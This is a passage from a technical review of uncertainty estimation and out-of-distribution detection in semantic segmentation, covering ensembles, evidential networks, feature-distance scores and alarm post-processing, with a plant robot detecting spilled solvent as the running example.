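| Ambiguous | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Disputed | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Agreed | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The ambiguous and disputed pixels have the same average probabilities and the same total entropy, and differ only in how that entropy is split. A border between floor and machine should look like the ambiguous pixel, so a detector that uses mutual information should raise fewer false alarms along the outlines of familiar things. Repeated predictions help with the disputed pixel because either member alone has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so a single network would have given a confident label and no warning.

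The pixel on which both members agree could be clean floor or a puddle that both label as floor. The probabilities are identical in both cases, so no formula applied to them can tell the two apart. Disagreement reveals an error only if the members make different errors, which is far from guaranteed when they share a design, class list and training images.

An ensemble of networks trained with outlier exposure should respond to unknown objects as it would to ambiguous ones, with high total entropy and almost no mutual information, because every member has been trained to make uncertain predictions on unknown objects. A system that combines the two methods should therefore score pixels by total entropy, since mutual information would be low on the objects that outlier exposure is meant to help detect.

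*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) notes that the aleatoric and epistemic parts add up to a total with a fixed maximum, so the epistemic part must be zero when the aleatoric part is at its highest. If steam half hides an unlisted object and every member gives all the classes nearly equal probability, the mutual information will be low even though the object is unfamiliar as well as obscured.

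### The U-SEG comparison

Smith and Ferrie tested how much repeated predictions help in segmentation. They used Mask2Former with three choices of backbone, the part of the network that extracts image features. The images were real street scenes from Cityscapes and computer-generated ones from VIPER. They compared a baseline of one ordinary prediction with 38 ways of sampling repeated predictions, using MC dropout, test-time augmentation, earlier video frames or combinations of these. They did not test deep ensembles.

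Averaging repeated predictions is harder with Mask2Former because its region proposals have no fixed order, so proposal 4 in one pass may correspond to proposal 21 in the next. Smith and Ferrie match the proposals with the most similar masks across passes and then average them.

The evaluation covered three tasks. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses pairs of images that are identical except that one contains an added object from outside the class list, and that image should get the higher uncertainty score. In failure detection, images with more segmentation errors should get higher uncertainty scores. In calibration, the predicted probabilities should match how often the labels are right, so that about 70% of the pixels labelled with 70% confidence are correct.

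Sampling often improved OOD detection by a double-digit percentage over the baseline. Mutual information was clearly the best uncertainty measure for this task, which supports interpreting it as a sign of unfamiliarity. However, no configuration was reliably best across datasets and backbones, and combining several sources of samples mostly gave results between those of the individual sources. In failure detection, sampling sometimes did worse than the single prediction when the model also had to tell individual objects apart.

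The reported gains from sampling may be somewhat overstated. For OOD and failure detection, Smith and Ferrie report each configuration's best result over all the uncertainty measures it allows, so as not to handicap any method. Sampling allows eleven measures, while a single prediction allows six. But a plant operator has to choose a measure before the unknown object appears.

Relative gains are also weak evidence that a system is fit for use. When Smith and Ferrie trained a model on either VIPER or Cityscapes and tested it on the other, absolute performance in failure detection and calibration fell sharply, although sampling still gave fairly consistent double-digit gains in OOD detection. A plant differs from a street far more than these two datasets differ from each other.

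The most striking OOD results came from using earlier video frames. The program labels up to five previous frames, aligns the results with the current image by estimating how each pixel has moved, and treats them as extra ensemble members. But the added object exists only in the current image, so the predictions disagree exactly where the object is. Smith and Ferrie acknowledge that this makes the task artificially easy. Adding more frames made detection worse, probably because more frames without the object dilute the disagreement and alignment errors build up.

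In the plant, the solvent would normally be on the floor before the robot came round the corner. All the recent frames would show it, and the ensemble members could all label it as floor in every frame. Earlier frames would help much more with a sudden change in view, such as a tool falling onto the walkway.

The OOD test also gives one score per image, so it can show that sampling helps to recognise a scene that contains something unlisted, but not that sampling helps to locate it. A route planner needs that location.

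Mutual information looks less useful for detecting mistakes on known classes. Petschnigg and Pilz used scans of 13 work stations on a German car-body line, with nearly 600 million points in nine classes such as car, floor, column and clutter. They tested MC dropout and a Bayesian network, which learns a probability distribution for every weight and draws new weights on each pass. They discarded every point whose uncertainty was more than two standard deviations above the mean and measured the accuracy of the rest.

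On one station from the test set, discarding the 6.6% of points with high total entropy raised the Bayesian network's accuracy from 94.2% to 96.6%. Using mutual information instead discarded 4.1% of the points and raised accuracy to 95.5%. These figures imply that more than half of the wrong labels remained after filtering by total entropy, and about three quarters after filtering by mutual information. Most of the uncertain points lay on the ceiling, walls and columns, where hanging cables, tools and signs left holes in the scan. Such errors come largely from poor data, so it makes sense that aleatoric uncertainty dominated. The trial did not include objects outside the nine classes.

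### Separating the two kinds in practice

The formula always produces two numbers, but experiments are needed to test whether they correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. *ValUES* (Kahl, Lüth et al., 2024) tested this for segmentation, starting with artificial scenes of spheres and cubes. The borders were blurred to create ambiguity, and colours, shapes or positions were changed to create unfamiliarity. In these scenes, the two numbers behaved largely as the theory predicts.

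On real lung scans, the separation was much weaker. Doctors disagreed mostly about the edges of nodules, and the epistemic part often captured that ambiguity too. It was still better for detecting shifted data than the aleatoric part or the total on every dataset, although the advantage depended heavily on how much ambiguity the data contained. Only ensembles were consistently above average at OOD detection. Test-time augmentation often performed almost as well, and its mutual information behaved much like an ensemble's, which contradicts earlier claims that altered copies capture aleatoric uncertainty.

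Results were worse for whole photographs. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested twelve methods that produce several predictions, or a distribution over them, on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures. For every method, the two parts of the uncertainty had a rank correlation of at least 0.78, meaning they ranked the images in nearly the same order. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous pictures are also rarer in the training data, but the paper estimates that this accounts for at most 0.45. It concludes that the split fails in practice.

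De Jong and colleagues object that correlation is the wrong test, because accurate estimates of ambiguity and unfamiliarity have to correlate if the two occur together in the data. They propose changing one kind of uncertainty at a time and measuring how both estimates respond. They vary epistemic uncertainty by training on anything from 1% to 100% of the images, and aleatoric uncertainty by shuffling a growing share of the labels. Each estimate should change only with the kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure.

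An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet passed half of this test. Its mutual information closely followed the amount of training data and had a correlation of only about 0.02 with the label noise. Its average member entropy followed the noise, as it should, but also correlated strongly (0.95) with the effect of the amount of data. The mutual information result is the more useful one for hazard detection, because it means that ambiguity in familiar scenes should cause few false alarms. But because the average member entropy also responds to the amount of data, it may absorb part of the signal from something unfamiliar, and a detector based on mutual information alone would ignore that part.

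The result depends on how the ensemble members were trained. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks from the same pretrained weights, the ensemble's mutual information was very small, and each uncertainty estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the wrong kind of uncertainty. This may partly explain the ImageNet correlations, since Mucsányi and colleagues also used pretrained networks. It matters in a plant, where a team with few images of its own would almost certainly start from a pretrained model. Five networks fine-tuned from that model may not make independent predictions.

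Another way to settle the dispute is to use data for which the true uncertainty is known. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the inputs of 13 real tables of measurements and generated the values to predict from known random functions with known noise. They could then calculate how much uncertainty the training data left. The true correlation between the spread of plausible functions and the noise averaged 0.42. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.36 for the ensemble, slightly below the true value, and 0.50 for MC dropout. By this measure, the estimates mix the two kinds of uncertainty less than earlier work suggested, though predicting a number from a table is very different from labelling pixels.

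Another problem in segmentation is that the epistemic part can be very small. Christensen and colleagues compared 19 combinations of methods on three sets of medical images. In every combination with a real source of disagreement, the epistemic part averaged less than a fifth of the aleatoric part, even on OOD images. The members had mostly learned the same answer, which the researchers call epistemic collapse. A small epistemic part can still rank images correctly, but the total is then almost entirely aleatoric. Multiplying the epistemic part by a constant before adding it did not help.

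This affected ensembles less than MC dropout. Ensembles were also best at OOD detection, probably because separate training runs produce more varied networks than random changes to a single network. An ensemble of ordinary softmax networks did very well, and more elaborate models of ambiguity added little. Where training five networks takes too much computation, Christensen and colleagues suggest using dropout instead.

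One possible remedy is to stop deriving the epistemic and aleatoric estimates from the same probabilities. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each estimate its own parameters and training target. The target is reducible prediction error for the epistemic estimate and lasting ambiguity in the labels for the aleatoric estimate. This substantially lowered the correlation between the two on five benchmarks. However, the epistemic estimate is trained on errors on available data, which include no examples of the errors that an unimagined hazard will cause.

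Nearly all of this evidence concerns changed conditions, label noise or small training sets. Christensen and colleagues, for instance, used two kinds of OOD images: scans that were blurred, noisy or otherwise altered, and eye photographs from other cameras. The results support ensembles trained from scratch as the best source of disagreement, but they are weaker evidence about objects missing from the class list. U-SEG is more relevant to such objects, although it includes no ensembles.

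### Errors that all members share

The experiment with known truth also shows how serious a problem it is when repeated predictions agree on a pixel but are wrong. Wizgall and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into the spread of the functions that remain plausible after training and the distance between the model's prediction and the centre of those functions, which is an error in the model itself. For example, a network that is too simple for the task can be far off even though repeated training gives nearly the same result each time.

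For all 17 methods tested, the epistemic estimate tracked the spread between repeated predictions more closely than it tracked the full epistemic uncertainty. The methods largely missed the model's own error, so a wrong prediction could look certain. In the plant, the missing puddle class is an error of this kind, and training more members cannot correct it because they all have the same four classes.

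Disagreement nevertheless detects some things that other scores miss. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on measurements of white wine and tested whether their epistemic uncertainty estimates could identify red wine. Red wines differ so much overall that measuring distance from the training data gave an AUROC of 0.98, and the ensemble reached 0.97. The researchers then chose red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, so that only unusual combinations of properties distinguished the reds. The ensemble now did best, but its AUROC was only 0.67. A classifier trained on both kinds of wine reached 0.95, so the measurements contained most of the information needed to tell them apart, but the ensemble's disagreement did not reveal it.

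## Evidence outputs and distance from the training data

Several networks can all label a puddle as floor even though none was trained on a similar image. Two other groups of methods try to measure more directly how well the training images support a prediction, usually in a single pass through the network. Evidential networks learn to output an amount of evidence for each class. Feature-based methods compare a pixel's features, the numbers from which a network computes its logits, with those of the training images.

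### Evidence as counts

An evidential network has no softmax. It turns each logit into a non-negative number, the evidence for that class. One way is ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Adding one to the evidence $e_k$ gives a parameter $\alpha_k$, and the parameters together define a Dirichlet distribution. This is a probability distribution over all the ways of dividing probability among the classes, so it describes both a best estimate of the division and how firm that estimate is. With *K* classes,

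$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

Here $p_k$ is the estimated probability of class *k* and *u* is the uncertainty, also called vacuity.

The evidence resembles a count of similar pixels seen in training. In the imaginary plant, parameters of (41, 1, 1, 1) would correspond to forty such pixels, all floor, and (11, 11, 11, 11) to forty pixels, ten from each class.

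| Case | Parameters | Sum | Uncertainty | Probability of floor | Standard deviation of that probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Evidence for floor | 41, 1, 1, 1 | 44 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Conflicting evidence | 11, 11, 11, 11 | 44 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Evidential uncertainty can distinguish no evidence from conflicting evidence, but entropy cannot, because all four classes have a probability of 0.25 in both cases. A border between floor and machine might have parameters of (21, 21, 1, 1), which also give an uncertainty of 0.09, so the outlines of familiar things should cause few false alarms. The puddle would have high uncertainty if it produced little evidence for any class.

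Whether it does depends on training. A common loss adds up, over the classes, the squared error of each probability and its variance under the Dirichlet distribution:

$$\sum_k \left[(p_k - y_k)^2 + \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{S+1}\right]$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For a floor pixel, the loss is 0.01 with evidence for floor, 0.90 with no evidence and 0.77 with conflicting evidence. A network that cannot classify a pixel therefore gets a lower loss by outputting a lot of conflicting evidence than by outputting none. Many training schemes add a penalty that pulls the parameters back towards (1, 1, 1, 1).

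### The Wasserstein loss

The squared-error loss also pushes predictions towards certainty about one class. Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation via Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty*, argue that this makes evidential networks overconfident about unknown objects, and they replace most of the squared-error loss with a Wasserstein loss. The Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability. If every move between classes takes the same effort, the loss is $1 - p_y$, the probability given to the wrong classes. With four classes, it is 0.75 both when there is no evidence and when there is equal evidence for every class, so adding equal conflicting evidence does not lower it.

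The team trained DeepLabV3+, a convolutional segmentation network, on 2,975 Cityscapes images with no stand-ins for unknown objects. On RoadAnomaly21, a set of 100 images of animals, odd vehicles and other unusual things, average precision was 0.33 with the squared-error loss, 0.40 with the Wasserstein loss and up to 0.54 with a mixture of the two. Entropy from an ordinary network scored 0.30.

The results varied widely with the weights given to the parts of the loss. On RoadObstacle21, a set of 412 images of obstacles on roads, the mixtures' average precision ranged from 0.03 to 0.31, while entropy's was 0.28. The team chose weights by their results on LostAndFound, another of the three test sets, and the weights that did best there gave an average precision of 0.03 on RoadObstacle21.

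The same team's longer analysis, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2026), compares its method, in one fixed setting, with seven others on four test sets. The setting uses a second-order Wasserstein loss, which is meant to weight large errors more heavily. The table gives average precision followed by FPR95 for this method and three of the others. The gradient score needs a backward pass through the network, and the Mahalanobis score is a distance explained below.

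| Test set | Entropy | Gradient score | Mahalanobis | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | 0.47 / 0.22 | 0.69 / 0.10 | 0.55 / 0.13 | 0.63 / 0.49 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.17 / 0.20 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.07 / 0.54 |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | 0.16 / 0.36 | 0.27 / 0.37 | 0.33 / 0.09 | 0.18 / 0.44 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 0.30 / 0.73 | 0.43 / 0.56 | 0.20 / 0.87 | 0.58 / 0.52 |

The evidential method is clearly best on RoadAnomaly21. On the other three datasets it has a higher FPR95 than plain entropy, and on RoadObstacle21 its average precision is a quarter of entropy's. Brosch and colleagues conclude that their gains on RoadObstacle21 are particularly clear, but their figures contradict this.

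The method also made ordinary segmentation worse. A standard DeepLabV3+ had an mIoU of 80%, while the versions trained with second-order losses averaged 56% and reached 63% at best. A plant robot that used one of these versions to detect hazards would map floors and machines much less accurately. SegFormer, a transformer network, lost only about three percentage points, from 84.0% to 80.6%. With a third-order loss, it also reached an average precision of 0.65 on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.42 on RoadObstacle21, although these are the best results from several settings for each test set.

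SegFormer first needed a different evidence function. Its logits typically ranged from −30 to 5, and about 12% of pixels had only negative logits. ReLU turns these into zero evidence for every class, so a floor pixel with logits of (−2, −5, −7, −8) would get the maximum uncertainty of 1 even though the floor logit is clearly the highest. The team switched to softplus, which is smooth and always positive, and preserves the order of the logits.

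*Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) found that evidential models also cannot learn from training examples in the zero-evidence region. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) addresses this problem by encouraging evidence for the correct class. With five training pictures per class, this method raised the AUROC for separating everyday photographs from house numbers from 0.63 to 0.88. That test used one minus the maximum probability as its score, so the result provides little information about *K*/*S*.

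### Evidence for known and unknown

*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) applies evidential training to a different decision, whether a pixel is known or unknown. Like outlier exposure, the method needs stand-ins for unknown objects, so it pastes COCO objects into Cityscapes images. The main network, DINOv2, is left unchanged and computes 1,024 features for each patch of 14 by 14 pixels. A small added classifier uses these features to output evidence for "known" and "unknown".

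The score estimates a likelihood ratio, which is how common a feature vector *x* is among unknown things divided by how common it is among known ones. If the training mix contains equal amounts of both, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{unknown})}{p(x \mid \text{known})} = \frac{P(\text{unknown} \mid x)}{P(\text{known} \mid x)} \approx \frac{\alpha_{\text{unknown}}}{\alpha_{\text{known}}}$$

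If the amounts differ, the ratio changes only by a constant factor, which the alarm threshold can absorb.

If a puddle resembles neither the stand-ins nor the ordinary images, an ordinary classifier might give it a ratio of 1,000 or 0.001. An evidential classifier that finds little evidence either way gives both parameters values close to 1, so their ratio is also close to 1. Familiar pixels should have ratios far below 1, so the puddle would still look suspicious.

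To illustrate the difference, the team drew a million numbers from two overlapping bell curves, centred on −0.4 and 0.4, and trained both kinds of classifier to tell which curve a number came from. At 0, both gave a probability of one half, and the evidential classifier's evidence output was high. Far from 0, where there was hardly any training data, the ordinary classifier became confident, while the evidential classifier's evidence output fell. The ordinary classifier's confidence was justified in this example, since the formulas for the curves give a 0.99 probability that a number at 6 came from the curve centred on 0.4. Evidential training made the classifier more cautious, which helps only where extrapolating from the training data would give wrong answers.

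On road scenes, the evidential classifier outperformed an ordinary classifier with the same design and training images. Across five test sets, it had an average FPR95 of 0.025 and an average precision of 0.91, compared with 0.044 and 0.87 for the ordinary classifier. The largest gain was on LostAndFound, where the boxes and pallets differ most from the pasted objects. FPR95 fell from 0.066 to 0.012 on that set, and average precision rose from 0.74 to 0.81. This is good evidence that the evidential classifier's caution helps when stand-ins and real obstacles differ.

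Hölle and colleagues' claim to the lowest average false positive rate of all published methods is weaker, because most competing methods have results for only some of the five sets. UNO, which was trained on more data, averages 0.024 on the four sets for which its rates are listed, compared with 0.028 for Hölle and colleagues' method on the same four.

More cautious outputs may also mean lower "unknown" scores for very unusual objects. On one test set, the ordinary classifier gave features far from every known class a high average probability of "unknown", and the evidential classifier gave them a lower one. Hölle and colleagues count this as an improvement because it avoids overconfident extrapolation. In a plant, though, features unlike anything in the training images are a good reason to raise an alarm.

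### Does the evidence measure knowledge?

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, show that evidential uncertainty, unlike true epistemic uncertainty, does not shrink as the training data grow. For a wide class of evidential losses, they prove that training pushes the parameters for an input *x* towards a fixed target:

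$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,p(k \mid x)$$

Here $p(k \mid x)$ is the true probability of class *k*, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty that pulls the parameters towards (1, 1, 1, 1). For an unmistakable floor pixel, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 gives a target of (11, 1, 1, 1) and an uncertainty of 0.29, while a $\lambda$ of 0.01 gives (101, 1, 1, 1) and 0.04. The formula does not include the number of training images, so the "forty similar pixels" would reflect an engineer's choice of $\lambda$ rather than the training data. The squared-error loss does not have such a simple target, but the same argument applies.

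Their experiments agree with the theory. As the team added training images, accuracy rose while epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty changed with $\lambda$, although the ambiguity of the images had not changed.

The formula also does not determine the network's output on unfamiliar inputs, since training without stand-ins never includes any. Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential methods are better understood as related to the energy score. If the parameters are the exponentials of the logits, energy equals $-\log S$, and *K*/*S* ranks pixels in the same order as energy. Such a network would have the same weakness as energy, because a puddle with high logits would receive a low uncertainty score.

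Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, reach a similar conclusion for a broad range of methods that predict classes, quantities or counts. They find that the uncertainty estimates are relative rather than absolute. They add that out-of-distribution detection needs only relative values, because unfamiliar inputs only have to score higher than familiar ones. An evidential detector could therefore work even if an uncertainty score of 0.3 had no meaning on its own.

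Defenders of the approach have mostly reinterpreted *K*/*S*. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) accept that it does not fall to zero with unlimited data. They attribute this to using a single network, which leaves out uncertainty about the network's weights. They argue that *K*/*S* reflects "distributional" uncertainty about the class probabilities of a given input, and they show that for large *S* it behaves like a recognised Bayesian measure. This clarifies what *K*/*S* means, but it still does not estimate how much more data would help. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) answers the complaint that the method is ad hoc by deriving its loss from Bayesian principles. It also shows that adding exactly one to the evidence minimises a theoretical bound on error, and it reports better out-of-distribution detection than earlier evidential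 methods.

Shen and colleagues address the problem differently. They train several networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The evidential network's uncertainty does shrink with more data, and it was among the best methods at detecting foreign images. The robot would still run only one network, but developers would have to train the others first.

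The standard versions have done poorly in independent tests. *probly* (2026) compared how well uncertainty methods distinguished ImageNet photographs from two collections of very different pictures. Evidential models were among the worst, while deep ensembles clearly beat a single ordinary network. The test used whole images, and the road results above are more mixed, but both sets of results together give little reason to prefer *K*/*S* to an ensemble where the robot's computer can run one.

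The formula also depends on the number of classes. McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, found published code for language models that treated unfamiliar four-option questions as if they had five options. In one test, this kind of mismatch raised the AUROC from 0.58 to 0.85 without any change to the model. A segmentation model uses the same classes for every pixel, so this error doesn't affect its rankings. But if the plant adds a fifth class that receives no evidence, the uncertainty of the well-supported floor pixel rises from 4/44 (0.09) to 5/45 (0.11), and engineers would have to set the alarm threshold again.

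### Distance in feature space

PostNet, one of the evidential networks in these comparisons, computes its evidence from the density of training features around a new input's features. Feature-based detectors use closeness to the training features directly as the score. They don't depend on the network having learned when to output little evidence, but they miss unfamiliar inputs whose features resemble those of the training data.

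Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector *h* lies from the centre $\mu_c$ of a class, relative to how widely that class normally varies:

$$d_c(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma_c$ describes the variances and correlations of the class's features. Suppose floor pixels have two uncorrelated features centred on zero, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. A shadowed patch at (3, 0) has a distance of 1, and a puddle at (0, 2) has a distance of 4. The puddle is nearer to the centre in a straight line, but its distance is larger because floor pixels vary little in the second feature. A detector computes the distance to every class and uses the smallest as its novelty score.

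Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a single, roughly elliptical cloud. If a plant's concrete floors have a feature value near −4 and its metal gratings have one near 4, the mean of the floor class is about 0, and a pixel at 0 looks typical even though no floor in the training images resembled it. Arnez, Radermacher and Terrier (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Deep Neural Network Latent Space Uncertainty*, suspect that this assumption failed in their small test with 120 car-camera images. Mahalanobis distance separated clean from soiled images with an AUROC of only 0.77, compared with 0.95 for a score based on the entropy of the network's internal features.

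A nearest-neighbour score requires no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution. The program stores features from training images and measures the distance from a new pixel's features to their closest stored neighbours, so a pixel with features halfway between those of concrete and grating is far from both. The program has to keep a large memory of features and search it for every pixel or patch. One hazard detector for indoor robots uses such a memory of image patches. On road scenes, the comparison by Hölle and colleagues includes cDNP, a nearest-neighbour method that uses no stand-ins. It had an average precision of 0.89 and an FPR95 of 0.11 on RoadAnomaly21, far better than the evidential and Mahalanobis scores from DeepLabV3+. The underlying networks differ, so the gap may come from better features as much as from the nearest-neighbour score.

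The way training arranges the features also affects novelty detection. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without a term that pulls each class into a tighter cluster. The term improved classification but lowered the average AUROC for detecting foreign images from 0.948 to 0.937. Ray attributes the drop to smaller gaps between classes and to distortion of the variances that Mahalanobis distance relies on. The difference is small, but it suggests that the network that classifies best may not have the best features for detecting novelty.

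Ray's detector, which combines Mahalanobis distance with other signals, beat a nearest-neighbour score (0.897) and an ensemble (0.883). The comparison was uneven because part of Ray's detector was trained on house-number images from the same collection as one of the three test sets.

### Gaussian mixtures on laser scans

A Gaussian mixture describes each class with several Gaussians, so concrete and grating can each have their own within the same class. Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* on SemanticKITTI, a collection of laser scans from a car. Each scan was laid out as an image, and their network, which learned 19 classes, had 32 features for each pixel. The unknown objects were those outside these classes, such as rubbish bins, placards and animals.

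The mixture had two components per class. The method treats their centres and widths as uncertain, draws 20 plausible versions of the mixture, and uses each version to predict a label. The novelty score is the entropy of those 20 labels. All methods in the table used the same basic network design.

| Method | AUROC | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
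| Deep ensemble, total entropy | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| One Gaussian mixture, entropy | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| 20 sampled mixtures, entropy of votes | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The mixture accounted for about three quarters of the drop in FPR95 from 0.76 to 0.40, and the sampling accounted for the rest. The ensemble might have done better with mutual information, but the comparison includes only its total entropy.

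Even the best score flagged 40% of the familiar pixels. Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner found false alarms on thin structures such as poles and fences, and on known objects that the network mislabelled. Process plants are also full of thin structures, such as pipes, cables and railings.

The vote also does not measure distance from the training data. A pixel far from every cloud scores zero if all 20 versions agree on its class. The score detects unfamiliar things only when small changes to the mixture change the winning label, so it shares some of the weakness of ensembles whose members make the same mistake.

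### Prototypes and changes of site

A designer can decide where the classes should lie in feature space before training, rather than measure the clouds that training produces. In *Lightweight Uncertainty Quantification with Simplex Semantic Segmentation for Terrain Traversability* (2024), Dijk, Burghouts and colleagues gave each class a fixed direction in that space, called a prototype, and set the prototypes as far apart as possible. Four prototypes would point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Training pulls each pixel's features towards the prototype of its class, in the hope that the features of unknown things will fall between the prototypes. The less a pixel's features match their best prototype, the higher the pixel's uncertainty.

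The team trained DeepLabV3+ on Rellis-3D, a set of 6,235 labelled off-road images, with six terrain classes such as smooth, rough and forbidden. The added module had 1,285 weights, about 0.01% of the network's total. The test compared Rellis-3D images with images from other sources, counting every pixel in those other images as unfamiliar. In an encouraging early result for real hazards, AUROC for pictures of fog and fire rose from 0.48 with the ordinary network, no better than chance, to 0.88 with prototypes.

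But the same module had an AUROC of 0.90 on images from an indoor robot and 0.85 on aerial images of people. By this measure, an ordinary indoor scene was at least as unfamiliar as fire. A robot trained outdoors could raise alarms almost everywhere inside a building.

This problem affects all feature-based scores, because new lamps, another camera or a different floor coating can shift the features of every pixel at once. If new lighting shifts the floor's second feature by 2, clean floor at the centre of its class moves from a Mahalanobis distance of 0 to 4, the distance the puddle had before. If the puddle shifts by the same amount, its distance becomes 8, so it still ranks above the floor within the image, but a threshold set under the old lamps would flag both.

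Something similar may explain why the Mahalanobis score in the 2026 road comparison had an FPR95 of 0.09 on Fishyscapes LostAndFound but 0.87 on RoadAnomaly21, whose scenes differ more overall from the training images. Engineers could collect new features at each site and recompute the class centres, but the detector would then treat any leak already on the floor during collection as normal.

The opposite failure occurs when an unknown object has the features of a known class. The likelihood-ratio detector of Hölle and colleagues often missed tyres and parts of trailers, because similar parts belong to known vehicles in the training images. In a plant, a misplaced valve or a detached length of pipe could go unnoticed for the same reason. A puddle of clear solvent is even harder to detect, because a network that has learned to label floors correctly despite stains, shadows and reflections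 may also have learned to ignore the differences that would reveal the puddle. The puddle's features then lie in the middle of the floor class, and neither a better distance formula nor a larger memory of training features can separate it from the floor.

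## From pixel scores to an alarm

A robot has to turn a score map, which can hold a million numbers, into a single decision, such as whether to keep walking. A typical program smooths the map, flags the pixels above a threshold, groups them into regions, discards regions that look like false alarms, and checks whether the rest persist over several frames. These steps reduce false alarms, but any of them can also remove a real hazard.

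### From pixels to regions

Smoothing replaces each pixel's score with the average over its neighbourhood. Suppose ordinary floor scores 0.1, the threshold is 0.5, and the program averages over blocks of three by three pixels. A single noisy pixel at 0.9 falls to 0.19 and is no longer flagged. But a drop of solvent that covers two by two pixels, also at 0.9, falls to 0.46 and is missed. A drop of three by three pixels is still detected, but shrinks from nine flagged pixels to five. The block size therefore limits how small a hazard the robot can detect from a given distance.

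The program then joins touching flagged pixels into regions (connected components). Many of these are specks or thin bands along the outlines of familiar objects. Simple rules can remove them, for instance by ignoring very small regions and anything close to a border between two predicted classes. But if the model labels a puddle as a patchwork of floor and pipe, the border rule may erase most of the puddle, because the patchwork contains many such borders.

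Location can also help filter out false alarms. Shoeb, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Have We Ever Encountered This Before?*, searched driving videos for unknown obstacles with the RbA score and kept only those on the road. An obstacle leaves a hole in the area that the model labels as road, so they first filled such holes by expanding the road area and then shrinking it. A plant robot could do the same with its walkway and avoid many false alarms from machinery beyond the walkway. However, it would also miss hazards outside the walkway area of the image, such as a jet of steam from a pipe at head height.

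Some decisions, such as whether to trust the current camera view at all, need one score for the whole image. The usual choice is the average over all pixels, but a small hazard barely changes it. If ordinary pixels score 0.05 and a puddle covering 1% of the image scores 0.9, the average is 0.059. Slightly dimmer lamps that raised every pixel's score to 0.06 would produce a higher average than the puddle. *Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining pixel scores into one image score in ten OOD tests, most of them on medical or microscope images. Plain averaging performed close to chance in six of the ten tests.

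Averaging the pixels' uncertainty scores within each predicted class and then across classes was among the best methods. Averaging only the scores above a threshold did worst, perhaps because that average can fall when uncertainty rises. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, two pixels scoring 0.9 and 0.4 give an average of 0.9, because only the first is counted. If the second pixel rises to 0.6, both are counted and the average drops to 0.75.

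### Judging each region with a second model

Meta-classification replaces crude, fixed rules about size and position with a small second model that estimates the probability that each region is genuine. This model uses a short list of numbers for each region, such as the mean uncertainty, how much the uncertainty varies, and the region's size and shape, rather than the image itself. *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation* (2018) tested this approach on street scenes and brain scans.

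Logistic regression is a common choice for the second model. With two inputs, it computes

$$P(\text{genuine}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1x_1+w_2x_2)}}$$

Here $x_1$ could be the region's mean entropy as a fraction of the maximum, and $x_2$ the number of pixels in its interior divided by the number on its edge. Training sets the weights. For example, two regions might each have 300 pixels and a mean entropy of 0.8. One is a strip along the side of a machine, 100 pixels long and 3 wide, and the other is a patch of 20 by 15 pixels on the floor. The ratio $x_2$ is 0.49 for the strip and 3.5 for the patch. With invented weights of $b=-4$, $w_1=3$ and $w_2=1$, the strip has a probability of 0.25 and the patch 0.87. The same weights would also reject a trickle of solvent, because it is long and narrow like the strip.

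Chan and colleagues applied logistic regression to the entropy maps of the network they had retrained on stand-ins. They counted errors on 1,203 street images with obstacles, and treated a region as genuine if at least one of its pixels lay on an obstacle.

| Entropy threshold (share of maximum) | False regions, before → after second model | Missed obstacles, before → after |
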